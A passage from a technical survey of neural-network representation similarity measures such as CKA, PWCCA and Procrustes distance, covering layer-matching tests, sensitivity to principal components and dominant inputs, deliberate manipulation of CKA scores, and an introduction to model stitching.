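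Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, and linear regression 45.4%. Mean CCA was right 1.4% of the time, SVCCA 9.9% and PWCCA 11.1%. Changing SVCCA's variance threshold didn't help. Linear HSIC, which lacks CKA's correction for the scale of the activations, was right only 22.2% of the time, so CKA's success here depends heavily on that correction.

Chance correlations probably explain part of CCA's failure. If each channel at each position counts as a neuron, the first layer of this network has 16,384 neurons and the last one before the output has 64. On the 50,000 training images, the 64-neuron layer's mean squared canonical correlation with an unrelated layer is about 0.33 if the other layer has 16,384 neurons and about 0.001 if it has 64. Chance alone therefore gives wide layers much higher scores, whether or not they are the true counterpart.

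A result in the appendix of the same paper supports this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. All 12 sublayers had the same width, and the comparison inputs were 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), so no layer had a built-in advantage. Every index now did far better than guessing. PWCCA was right 87% to 96% of the time and linear CKA 74% to 96%, depending on where in the sublayer the researchers read the activations. PWCCA did better at three of the four places. The 2019 paper's best-known finding, that CKA can match layers and CCA can't, therefore holds only for its convolutional networks.

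Balogh and Jelasity later ran the test on two other image classifiers, using ten copies of each. The first, ResNet-18, is a convolutional network whose eight blocks each add their input to their output. The second, a small vision transformer, cuts an image into patches and processes them as tokens in 12 blocks. The table combines these results with those of Kornblith and colleagues. For the translation encoder, it uses the output of each sublayer.

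| Correct matches | Ten-layer convolutional network | Translation encoder | ResNet-18 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 90.9% | – | – |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% | – | – |
| Procrustes distance | – | – | 19.2% | 18.3% |

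PWCCA's three results on image classifiers equal the rate for random guessing to the last digit. Random guessing would rarely match that rate so exactly, but an index that gave the same layer every time always would. PWCCA therefore probably gave the same layer every time within each architecture.

Procrustes distance did badly on both of the newer networks. A failure to rescale the activations can't explain this, because Balogh and Jelasity first centered each matrix and divided it by its norm. A more serious problem is that they prepared the activations differently for different indices. For CKA, they flattened each image's activations into one row. For Procrustes and PWCCA, they treated every position in the image, or every token, as a separate input, except when two convolutional layers had grids of different sizes, where they averaged each channel over all positions.

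ResNet-18's blocks come in pairs with the same grid size. Comparing a block with its true counterpart would then use separate positions, while comparing it with six of the other seven blocks would use averages. Averaging removes spatial detail where two networks may differ, and it leaves far fewer rows, which raises chance similarity. Both effects favor the wrong blocks, so the 19% is weak evidence against Procrustes. The vision transformer avoids this problem because all its blocks have the same number of tokens, and there Procrustes was right about half as often as CKA. But the two indices still had different kinds of input, and a fair comparison would prepare the activations the same way for both.

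CKA's result on the vision transformer is hard to interpret. It is four times the rate for guessing but far below the 96% for ResNet-18. Balogh and Jelasity connect the poor results of all the indices to a 2021 finding by Raghu and colleagues that the layers of vision transformers are more alike than those of convolutional networks. If neighboring blocks are almost the same, choosing the block next to the right one is a small mistake, but the test counts it the same as choosing a block at the other end of the network. The average distance between the chosen block and the right one would be more informative.

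### What layer matching leaves untested

Layer matching depends only on the order of the scores. An index that gave 0.99 to the right layer and 0.98 to every other layer would match every layer correctly. We therefore can't tell from a good result whether 0.7 is a high score, or whether a pair of networks that scores 0.8 is more alike than another pair that scores 0.7.

The test also assumes that layers in the same position do the same job. This is plausible for a network of ten layers, but it fails in networks with more layers than they need. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a convolutional network two, four and eight times. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.9% to 94.8% with the first doubling, then fell to 93.7% and 91.3%. In the deepest version, CKA was very high between the last layer and more than half of the others. As a check, they trained a linear probe on each layer,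 and probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The high CKA values therefore correctly indicated that the later layers added little. But a matching test on two copies of this network would count it as an error if CKA failed to distinguish these similar layers.

An index might also pass the test because of features that come from the architecture rather than learning. In convolutional networks, later layers have coarser grids and summarize larger areas of the image even before training. Running the same test on untrained networks would show how much this contributes. Kornblith and colleagues plotted CKA between untrained networks but reported no matching rate for them.

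### Random seeds against depth

Ding and colleagues ran a harder test that compares the effect of retraining with the effect of depth. They pretrained BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons, from different random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, including the starting weights. They computed the distance from each layer of one model to every layer of the same model and of a second one, and averaged the results over five pairs of models. A good index should give a smaller distance between layer 7 of one model and layer 7 of the other than between layer 7 and distant layers of the same model.

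PWCCA failed this test because it placed layer 7 closer to every other layer of its own model than to layer 7 of the other model. Changing the seed therefore affected the result more than any change in depth. CKA placed layer 7 closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. With Procrustes distance, a layer of the same model had to be at least four or five layers away from layer 7 to be farther from it than the other model's layer 7 was.

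PWCCA's failure here is compatible with its success on the translation encoders. Layer matching compares only scores between two separately trained networks, so if retraining lowers all of those scores by the same amount, the correct layer still scores highest. Ding and colleagues compare these scores with scores between layers of the same network, so the drop would affect their result.

They suggest that random starting weights mainly affect the unimportant principal components, while successive layers of one network tend to preserve those components. This can affect measures in the CCA family, as in the eleven-neuron example, where mean CCA was high for layers that shared only the small directions and low for layers that shared only the large one.

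The test treats differences between seeds as noise, an assumption that Ding and colleagues themselves question. They studied 100 BERT models fine-tuned from the same starting point with different seeds. The models performed similarly on ordinary test data, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on sentence pairs built to expose a shortcut based on shared words. An index that detects a difference between two such models may therefore be correct. It still seems wrong for an index to rate a change of seed as a larger difference than the whole depth of a network, because Ding and colleagues found that depth affected the accuracy of linear probes much more than the seed did.

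### Deleting principal components

In their second test, Ding and colleagues altered a representation themselves, so they knew that it differed from the original and roughly how much the difference mattered. They took one layer of BERT base, deleted its principal components one after another, starting with the smallest, and compared what was left with the original. They also trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews. With all 768 components of the last layer, a probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

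The threshold for detecting the damage was the average distance between models trained from different seeds. The table shows when each index crossed it in the last layer.

| Index | Components deleted at the threshold | Components left | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | About 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | About 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | About 23 | 63% |

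CKA did not show a larger difference than an ordinary change of random seed produces until the probe had lost 17 of its 30 points of accuracy above chance. Ding and colleagues summarize this by saying that CKA misses changes in all but the top ten components, although 3% of the 768 components is about 23.

The formulas explain why CKA is so slow to react. If we keep only the $k$ largest components, with variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$, the scores between the original and the reduced version are

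$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},\qquad \text{Procrustes similarity}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}}.$$

Suppose the variances of the 768 components fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, though BERT's may fall off differently.

| Components left | Linear CKA | Normalized Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 346 | 0.9995 | 0.94 |
| 115 | 0.998 | 0.86 |
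| 23 | 0.987 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

Deleting 745 of the 768 directions lowers CKA by about 0.01. A separately trained network is unlikely to match the original that closely, so a threshold based on differences between seeds will always be hard for CKA to reach. PWCCA detected the damage earliest, even though its distances between seeds were large compared with its distances between layers.

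This is strong evidence that CKA can stay high when usable information is lost, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice. Training doesn't normally remove hundreds of small components while leaving the large ones unchanged. The result also comes from only one task, and a different task might depend only on the largest components. Ding and colleagues didn't feed the reduced activations into the rest of BERT, so they didn't measure how much the model's own predictions would suffer.

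CKA was least affected by the seed, and PWCCA was best at detecting the deletions. CKA gives small components less weight than PWCCA does, which explains both results. Separately trained networks differ most in these components, but the components can also hold useful information. Procrustes gives them intermediate weight and ranked between the other two in both tests. A fixed weighting can do best on both tests only if the components that vary with the seed are also the ones that don't matter.

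### Real labels, random labels and no training

High scores should also be rare between networks that have learned very different things. Davari and colleagues compared three versions of a nine-layer convolutional network. One was trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, another was trained on the same images with random labels, which it could only memorize, and the third was left untrained with random weights. Averaged over five seeds, CKA between the normally trained network and each of the other two was relatively high in the early layers. Davari and colleagues used the debiased estimator of HSIC, so chance similarity doesn't explain this.

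They then looked at the filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position in the image. In the first two layers, the filters looked very different in the three networks. Linear probes also supported their claim that the features weren't equally useful. They concluded that a high CKA between early layers doesn't mean the networks have learned similar or equally useful features.

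That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't follow that the scores were wrong, because different filters can produce the same geometry. Suppose one layer has a filter for brightness and a filter for edges, while another has the sum and the difference of the two. The filters look quite different, but apart from an overall change of scale, the second layer is a rotation or reflection of the first, so the relative distances between images are identical. More generally, if $P$ holds the image patches and $W$ the filters, the activations before any nonlinearity are $PW$ and the kernel matrix is

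$$PWW^\top P^\top .$$

The filters affect the geometry only through $WW^\top$, which many different sets of filters share. Photographs also vary far more in broad patterns of light and dark than in fine detail. Two layers that both pass on those broad patterns will have a high CKA even if their $WW^\top$ differs, and a layer with random filters usually passes them on.

Other work suggests that early layers really do change little during training. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) reports that CKA between the first layers of trained and untrained networks can be nearly 1, and cites a value slightly above 0.8 from the 2019 CKA paper. It also proposes a measure based on how linear probes divide up the activation space, so its case doesn't rest on CKA alone. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022) likewise found that early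 layers change less during training than later ones. In the 2019 paper, however, Kornblith and colleagues emphasize that networks trained on two different image collections had similar early layers, which were much less similar to those of untrained networks.

The high CKA scores can be consistent with the probe results. Trained and untrained layers may share the high-variance directions that dominate CKA, because those directions come from the image, while training may have put useful information into lower-variance directions that a probe can detect. A high CKA between early layers therefore doesn't show that two networks learned the same thing, since an untrained network can also score high against a trained one.

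If early layers change little under almost any training, a high CKA score between those layers before and after fine-tuning doesn't show that their stability is specific to the fine-tuning task. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* therefore recommends comparing such a result with one from another training setup. Because a CKA value is hard to interpret alone, the paper also trains networks on random and partly random labels to measure how much the layers change when the labels have less structure to learn.

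### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two layers may be alike because both preserve the similarities between the raw images. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) tries to correct for this with an index called deconfounded CKA, or dCKA. The index uses linear regression to remove from each kernel matrix the part that those similarities can predict, then compares what remains.

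For centered kernel matrices, the result depends on three ordinary CKA scores. Let $s$ be the score between the two layers, and let $a$ and $b$ be each layer's score with the raw inputs. Then

$$\mathrm{dCKA}=\frac{s-ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}} .$$

Suppose two layers each have a CKA of 0.9 with the raw pixels. If their CKA with each other is 0.81, dCKA is 0, because the pixels account for all of the similarity. If it is 0.9, dCKA is 0.47. An early-layer CKA of 0.8 between a trained and an untrained network could therefore come entirely from the input images.

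CKA still matches layers correctly after the correction. Across five ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 from different initializations, both CKA and dCKA gave each layer its highest average score with its counterpart in the other models. Similarity between the raw images therefore can't be the only reason CKA passes this test on ResNet-18.

dCKA is useful for measuring what two networks share beyond the raw image. But passing on information about the image is part of what an early layer does, and if two layers do this in the same way, that similarity may matter too. The corrected score is also less stable when both layers' representations are close to the raw pixels, because the denominator is then small and minor errors in the three scores can change the result a lot.

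Shared class labels are another possible source of similarity. Two classifiers trained on the same ten classes both tend to place cats near cats and trucks near trucks, and this alone could produce a high CKA. Kornblith and colleagues tested this by computing CKA separately for the images of each class and averaging the results. The average was similar to the CKA for all images together, so the networks also arranged images within a class similarly.

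Two networks can have similar kernel matrices even though they rely on different features, if those features usually appear together. For example, one classifier might recognize cats by their ears and another by their fur, but most photographs of cats show both. To address this, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, rebuilt the comparison images. They adjusted each new image until it produced nearly the same activations in one network as the original photograph did, which left features that this network ignores free to differ. Networks with different architectures looked less alike on the rebuilt images than on ordinary ones. Those trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs looked more alike than those without this training. However, the rebuilt images may be unlike anything the other network saw in training, which could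 explain some of the drop in similarity.

### When a few inputs dominate

Some high scores come from just a few of the inputs used in the comparison. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2021) used CKA to compare all the layers within very wide or very deep image classifiers. A large group of later layers had high scores with one another and formed a bright square on the map of scores, which the researchers called the block structure. The 2022 follow-up mentioned earlier traced the block to a few dominant images with similar characteristics, so the high scores do not necessarily mean that all these layers do much the same thing.

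A calculation shows how few images this takes. Suppose two layers have nothing in common across 10,000 images, except that in both, the same 20 images lie far from the others, all in one direction. If both layers have a participation ratio of 25, linear CKA varies with the distance of those 20 images as follows.

| Distance of the 20 images, in typical norms | Linear CKA between the layers |
|---|---|
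| 0 | About 0 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.94 |

The score of 0.94 correctly reflects that the same 20 images have very large activations in both layers, but it doesn't show whether the layers represent the other 9,980 images (99.8% of the data) similarly. In networks that add each block's input to its output, an image with very large activations in one block would tend to keep them in the next, so the same images could dominate many layers in a row.

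High CKA scores across many layers can therefore have at least two explanations. The later layers may add little, as linear probes confirmed in the network that Kornblith and colleagues made eight times deeper, or a few images may produce the pattern, as in the networks that Nguyen and colleagues studied. The map of scores alone isn't enough to tell which explanation applies, but removing the images with the largest activations and computing CKA again would help. If the block of high scores disappears, the dominant images caused it, and if it remains, the layers are probably alike for most inputs.

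The same problem could arise in language models, where researchers often treat each token as a separate input. If one token in every hundred, such as the first token of each passage, were nine times the typical norm away from the rest in two otherwise unrelated layers, the layers' CKA would again be about 0.94. CKA can therefore depend on which tokens are included. Kornblith and colleagues, for instance, left out end-of-sentence tokens when they compared their translation encoders.

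Looking for dominant inputs takes little extra work. For each input $i$, compute its share of the squared length of the centered kernel matrix,

$$\frac{\sum_j K_{ij}^2}{\sum_{k,j}K_{kj}^2}.$$

These shares add up to 1, so with 10,000 inputs the average is 0.0001. In the example with 20 outlying images with norms 20 times the typical size, those images together account for about 94% of the total. Researchers who find that a few inputs dominate like this should report CKA both with and without them.

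## Changing a score on purpose while behavior stays the same

A few unusual inputs can distort a score by accident. Researchers have also changed CKA to values they chose in advance while barely changing the network's accuracy.

### Activity that the next layer ignores

Activations can move any distance in a direction at right angles to the next layer's weight vectors without affecting the outputs, but the movement changes a similarity index computed from the activations. These directions are the vectors $v$ with $Wv=0$, where $W$ is the next layer's weight matrix. They always exist when the next layer has fewer neurons. For example, a classifier with 64 neurons in its last hidden layer and ten outputs has at least 54 independent directions that don't affect the outputs. If the two layers have equal width, there may be no such direction at first, but further training can create one by adjusting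 the weights on both sides of the activations.

Suppose a layer's activity varies equally along 25 directions, and we add unrelated activity along another direction that the rest of the network ignores. Adding this activity to one of two identical layers lowers their similarity score, while adding the same activity to both of two unrelated layers raises theirs.

| Variance of the ignored activity, relative to all the rest | Identical layers, one altered: CKA | Procrustes similarity | Unrelated layers, both altered: CKA | Procrustes similarity |
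|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

CKA can therefore take almost any value while the outputs stay fixed. Procrustes similarity changes in the same way, but it takes more activity that doesn't affect the outputs. Mean CCA barely changes, staying at 1 for the identical layers and rising only to 1/26 (about 0.04) for the unrelated ones.

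### Moving points by hand

Davari and colleagues first tried this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and another 10,000 from a second cube centered 1.1 away along one axis. They then moved the second cluster in a random direction. Distances within each cluster stayed the same and the clusters remained separate, but linear CKA between the old and new arrangements quickly fell below 0.2. RBF CKA did too, with a bandwidth of either half the median distance or the full median distance.

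The limit theorem for moved subsets predicts that linear CKA should level off at about 0.11 here. By the same algebra, it should fall below 0.2 once the cluster has moved about 11 units, which is less than the typical distance between two points in the same cluster (12.9). Even so, this shift changes the geometry considerably. It increases the typical distance between points in different clusters from 13.0 to about 17, so one cloud of points becomes two. The low score is misleading only for someone who cares about separability or distances within the clusters, both of which the shift preserves.

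The shift did not change RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, but this does not show that the measure is robust. At that bandwidth, two points at the median distance have a kernel value of $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all distances within a cluster are similar, so the kernel matrix contains little more than each point's similarity to itself. Davari and colleagues also consider this bandwidth less informative than larger ones.

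They also multiplied artificial data by random invertible matrices, which a later layer could undo. Linear CKA dropped to about 0, even when the matrix entries had a small mean and standard deviation. The drop depends on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, since CKA ignores overall scale. In 1,000 dimensions, a mean of zero would give a CKA of about 0.71, while a mean equal to the standard deviation would give 0.06, because the matrix would then stretch one direction far more than the others.

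In the next experiment, Davari and colleagues used a trained nine-layer convolutional network. They took its last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and fitted a linear classifier (a support vector machine), which got about 91% of the images right. They then shifted the activations of one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. Averaged over the choice of class, CKA between the original and shifted activations fell toward 0, although the same classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both versions. The score fell below the limit of 0.28 in the earlier ten-class example. That example assumed that class averages account for half the variance and that the participation ratio is 25, so one or both were smaller in this layer.

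Shifting a single image had the same effect, but only at a much greater distance, which Davari and colleagues acknowledge is relatively high. They still think that so much influence from one point among thousands raises doubts about CKA. An image that far from the rest would at least stand out in a list of activation norms, whereas no single image in a shifted class needs to be extreme.

In all of these experiments, the researchers edited the activations directly. Nothing so far shows that a network could produce the shifted activations from real images.

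### Retraining a network to fit a chosen map

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) split a trained ResNet at one layer and inserted a linear map that initially changed nothing. They then trained only this map, with one loss term for correct classification and another that penalized CKA between the activations before and after it. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. For comparison, CKA averaged 0.92 between mapped activations and the second network's own when they fitted such maps between separately trained ResNets.

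Davari and colleagues retrained the whole network. Their target was the CKA map, a table $M$ whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$ of the same network. Starting from a trained network, they minimized

$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\left(M_{ij}-M^{\text{target}}_{ij}\right).$$

The distillation loss $\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}$ is small when the new network reproduces the original's outputs, and the sum is small when the new CKA map matches the target. For differences below 1, $\ln\cosh$ is close to half the squared difference, so large mismatches contribute the most to the sum.

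The weight $\lambda$, which balances the two goals, starts at 500 and changes during training. At each step, if accuracy on a separate validation set falls short of the original network's by more than a set tolerance, the procedure multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.8, which puts more emphasis on the outputs. Otherwise it divides $\lambda$ by 0.8, which puts more emphasis on the map. Davari and colleagues used the debiased estimator of HSIC throughout, so they weren't exploiting the small-sample bias.

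The three targets were to make the first and last layers alike, all layers alike, and all layers unlike. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images.

| Network and index | Original | First and last alike | All alike | All unlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA (0.8 × median) | 85.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA (0.4 × median) | 85.9% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
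| Vision transformer | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

Raising the scores reduced performance by at most 0.6 points in any of these settings. Lowering them all had an equally small effect for linear CKA in the convolutional network, but it reduced performance by 4.2 points with the narrower RBF kernel and by 3.5 points in the vision transformer. This may be because a single dominant pattern can make all layers alike, while making them all unlike requires a different pattern for each layer. The RBF kernel also limits how much any one input can contribute, so moving a few inputs far away isn't enough.

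Davari and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the retrained networks' predictions differ from the original's, so the networks may disagree on more images than these figures suggest, although the distillation loss makes large disagreement unlikely. They also tested the convolutional networks on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, and average accuracy again changed little.

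They used pictures as targets, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, to show how much control they had. The resulting maps closely resembled the pictures, and accuracy was between 85.3% and 85.7%. Allowing a larger loss of accuracy made the match closer. Not every picture is possible, because a CKA map is symmetric and its entries are cosines. For example, if layers 1 and 2 have a CKA of 1, they must have the same CKA with layer 3.

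For the most consequential target, Davari and colleagues used the map of a normal-width ResNet-34 classifier. They retrained versions two, four and five times as wide to match it.

| Width | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| 4× | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| 5× | 93.7% | 93.2% |

The wide networks lost their block structure, and their maps became nearly identical to the narrow network's. Results were similar for a second convolutional architecture, where accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points at up to ten times the usual width. Ordinary training produces block structure in wide networks, as earlier studies reported, but a wide network evidently doesn't need it to classify well. So we can infer little from block structure about how the network reaches its answers.

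Davari and colleagues also recomputed the maps on very different inputs, microscope images of lymph node tissue that were not used in the retraining. The wide networks' maps still resembled the narrow one's, so switching to new comparison inputs may not expose a manipulated network.

The objective didn't specify how to change the scores, so Davari and colleagues looked at what the training had done. For the network whose layers all scored as similar, they plotted the last hidden layer along its two largest principal components. Many images from a single class had moved far from all the others in one direction, so training had produced the subset shift. This is good evidence that real networks can produce such shifts from real images, although it comes from one layer of one network. If the same images dominate the kernel matrix in every layer, all the layers will have high CKA with each other,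 as with the shared ignored activity in the first table.

### Low CKA as a training goal

Other researchers lower similarity scores to improve ensembles, in which several networks vote on each answer. Voting helps most when the networks make different mistakes. *Exploring new ways* (2023) trains sequences of up to five ResNets to have dissimilar representations at a chosen layer and finds that the dissimilarity can be controlled precisely. The dissimilarity often spreads to neighboring layers, but the networks become more alike again after the next layer that lowers the spatial resolution. *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA* (2024) and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) both include CKA between ensemble members in the training objective.

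*AnchorRep* (2026) applies the idea to the security of language models. Some harmful prompts that break one model's safeguards also work on others, and the paper's hypothesis is that shared geometry makes this possible. It trains a small add-on that lowers a model's CKA with another model on harmful prompts at one intermediate layer.

A change in CKA is weaker evidence of success when CKA is the training target. An ensemble member might learn new features, or it might keep the old ones and shift its representations of a group of images along a direction that later layers ignore. Both would lower CKA, but only the new features would change which mistakes it makes. A language model could also shift its representations of harmful prompts without altering the directions that an attack exploits. Researchers therefore have to judge success by the ensemble's errors or the rate of successful attacks.

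*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* stores one input per row, so the numerator in its loss formula should be $\|X^\top Y\|_F^2$, but it is printed as $\|XY^\top\|_F^2$. The printed formula compares covariances between neurons in matching positions, so a network could lower the loss just by reordering its neurons. This may be a typo that isn't in the code.

### Optimizing data for a high score

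Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, manipulated scores without a network. They started from random data and adjusted it step by step to maximize its similarity to brain recordings from monkeys. During this process, they tested how well a linear classifier could read task information from the artificial data, such as whether the monkeys had to attend to the color or the motion of moving dots.

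They repeated this for recordings from five experiments. For each index and dataset, they noted the score at which classifier accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its level on the real recordings. On one dataset, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the index. It also varied between datasets for the same index. For angular Procrustes, it was 0.5 on one dataset and 0.8 on another.

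On one dataset, CKA and ordinary linear regression scores came close to 1 while the classifier still did worse than on the real recordings. Penalizing large regression weights and testing the fit on held-out conditions didn't fully solve the problem, since some penalty strengths still gave scores near 1 even when some task information was missing. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model encodes all the task information that the brain region does.

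The order in which the artificial data acquired the recordings' principal components suggests why. Whichever index was maximized, the data acquired the largest component first. They then acquired the smaller components at much lower scores when maximizing angular Procrustes than when maximizing CKA. This difference largely disappeared when all components had similar variance. Cloos and colleagues also predicted the pattern well from random data whose components had the same variances as those of the recordings.

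They also derived the effect of replacing one component with noise of equal variance. CKA falls in proportion to the square of the component's variance, and Procrustes similarity falls in proportion to the variance itself, which matches the weights given earlier. Angular Procrustes turns Procrustes similarity into an angle and rescales it so that 1 means identical and 0 means a right angle. The scores below are for the eleven-neuron layer from earlier, which has one direction of variance 100 and ten of variance 1.

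| Directions replaced by noise | CKA | Angular CKA | Procrustes similarity | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.914 |
| All ten small | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.909 | 0.726 |
| The large one | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.058 |

Part of the contrast between CKA and angular Procrustes comes from their different scales. Taking the angle spreads out values near 1, so a score of 0.9 is much harder to reach on angular Procrustes than on the plain version. The rest comes from how the indices weight variance, and it remains when both are expressed as angles.

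Cloos and colleagues note that their results depend on the optimization method as well as the indices. Gradient steps reach a high score in one way, and a trained network might reach the same score in another. The experiment shows that a high score is possible without the task information, but not how often this happens in real models.

### When manipulation is a realistic concern

Deliberately changing a score without changing behavior requires control over the weights or the activations. A researcher who trains two networks with the same standard procedure and compares them has no reason to suspect that anyone has done this. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that many applications may never encounter some of the problematic changes. They advise caution especially when the procedure that produced a model is unknown, inconsistent or uncontrolled,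 as with downloaded pretrained models.

Ordinary training could still produce milder shifts by accident. The dominant images behind block structure are one example. But training that favors small weights discourages activity that serves no purpose, and Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights leaves a network much less freedom in its representations. A useful test would be to add such noise to manipulated networks and their originals. If the manipulated networks lost accuracy faster, their unusual representations would be less likely to arise in ordinary training.

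The concern is most serious when someone benefits from a misleading score, as in the disputes over reused models mentioned earlier. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes several methods that use CKA to judge whether one language model derives from another. Csiszárik and colleagues warned in 2021 that work like theirs could help a malicious user avoid detection based on representational similarity.

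*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* focuses instead on the small-sample bias, since one of the methods uses only 200 inputs. Debiasing does not prevent deliberate changes to a score, as Davari and colleagues manipulated debiased scores. Their experiments used small image classifiers, so it is still unclear how hard it would be to disguise a large language model this way.

### Whether several indices together help

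Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity that measure captures. They suggest adding Procrustes distance, comparisons of how sparse the activations are, and plots of the data.

Cloos and colleagues optimized two similarity scores at once to find which combinations were possible. On the one dataset they show, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. A researcher who finds high CKA therefore learns more by also computing angular Procrustes, but CKA adds little once angular Procrustes is known to be high. A high angular Procrustes score also guaranteed a high score on ordinary linear regression. Scores from penalized regression tested on held-out conditions could vary independently of angular Procrustes, so those two measures together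 provide more separate information.

Indices can also contradict each other. When Cloos and colleagues compared trained recurrent networks with two sets of brain recordings, which networks scored as most similar to the brain depended on the index. In the first table of this section, activity with as much variance as everything else raises CKA between unrelated layers to 0.96, but Procrustes similarity is only 0.50 and mean CCA 0.04. A gap that large is useful because it suggests that one or a few directions dominate the score.

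Agreement among several indices is less reassuring when someone is trying to deceive. Neither the CKA-map experiments nor those of Cloos and colleagues tested whether a network could be retrained to reach chosen values on several indices while keeping its outputs. There is reason to expect that it could in a wide layer, because CKA, Procrustes similarity and mean CCA use only the activations and so cannot distinguish directions that the next layer uses from those it ignores. Ten times as much ignored activity would raise Procrustes similarity to 0.91, and spreading it over many shared directions would also raise mean CCA.

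A better safeguard is to remove the part of each input's activations that the next layer's weights, $W$, map to zero before computing an index. For a last hidden layer that feeds only the outputs, this removes exactly the activity that can't affect them. In earlier layers, some of the remaining activity may affect the next layer but cancel out later. Researchers would still need to compare the networks' outputs directly.

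## Model stitching and how it misleads

Model stitching feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another and measures how well the combination performs. The comparison therefore includes those later layers, whereas indices such as CKA use only a layer's activations.

### Joining two networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the technique in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. It has five steps.

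1. Take two trained networks and freeze all their weights.
2. Keep the layers of the sender $f$ up to layer $i$, written $f_{\le i}$, and the layers of the receiver $g$ after layer $j$, written $g_{>j}$.
3. Insert a small map $T$ between them. The stitched network is $h=g_{>j}\circ T\circ f_{\le i}$.
4. Train only $T$.
5. Compare the stitched network's accuracy on test inputs with the receiver's own accuracy.

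The map is usually affine, $T(a)=aM+b$. In convolutional networks it is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channels at every position in the image. In transformers the same map acts on every token. If the two layers have grids of different sizes, a resizing step comes first.

The map has to be simple because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. A common check is to repeat the stitching with an untrained sender. If the stitched network still performs well, its performance comes from the map.

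Stitching needs a map because the neurons of two networks don't match up. Lenc and Vedaldi tested stitching on image classifiers. Their receiver was AlexNet, an early convolutional network with an error of 43% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The senders were trained on ImageNet, on photographs of places, or on both. Without a map, the error was over 99%. With a trained map, the result depended on the layer and on the data the sender was trained on.

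| Convolutional layers taken from the sender | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic and the fifth is more specific to the task.

### Two ways to train the map

Task loss matching trains the map for correct final outputs:

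$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\,y\big)\right],$$

where $y$ is the label of input $x$ and $\ell$ is the classification loss. Csiszárik and colleagues also tried using the receiver's own outputs as the target instead of the labels, with very similar results.

Direct matching trains the map to reproduce the receiver's activations and ignores the labels:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\left\|T(f_{\le i}(x))-g_{\le j}(x)\right\|^2 .$$

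This is ordinary linear regression. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the centered activations of the two layers, the solution is $M=X^{+}Y$, where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, so gradient descent is unnecessary. Restricting $M$ to rotations and reflections gives the Procrustes problem.

Direct matching gives two scores, the accuracy of the stitched network and the error that remains in the activations. The error measures representational similarity.

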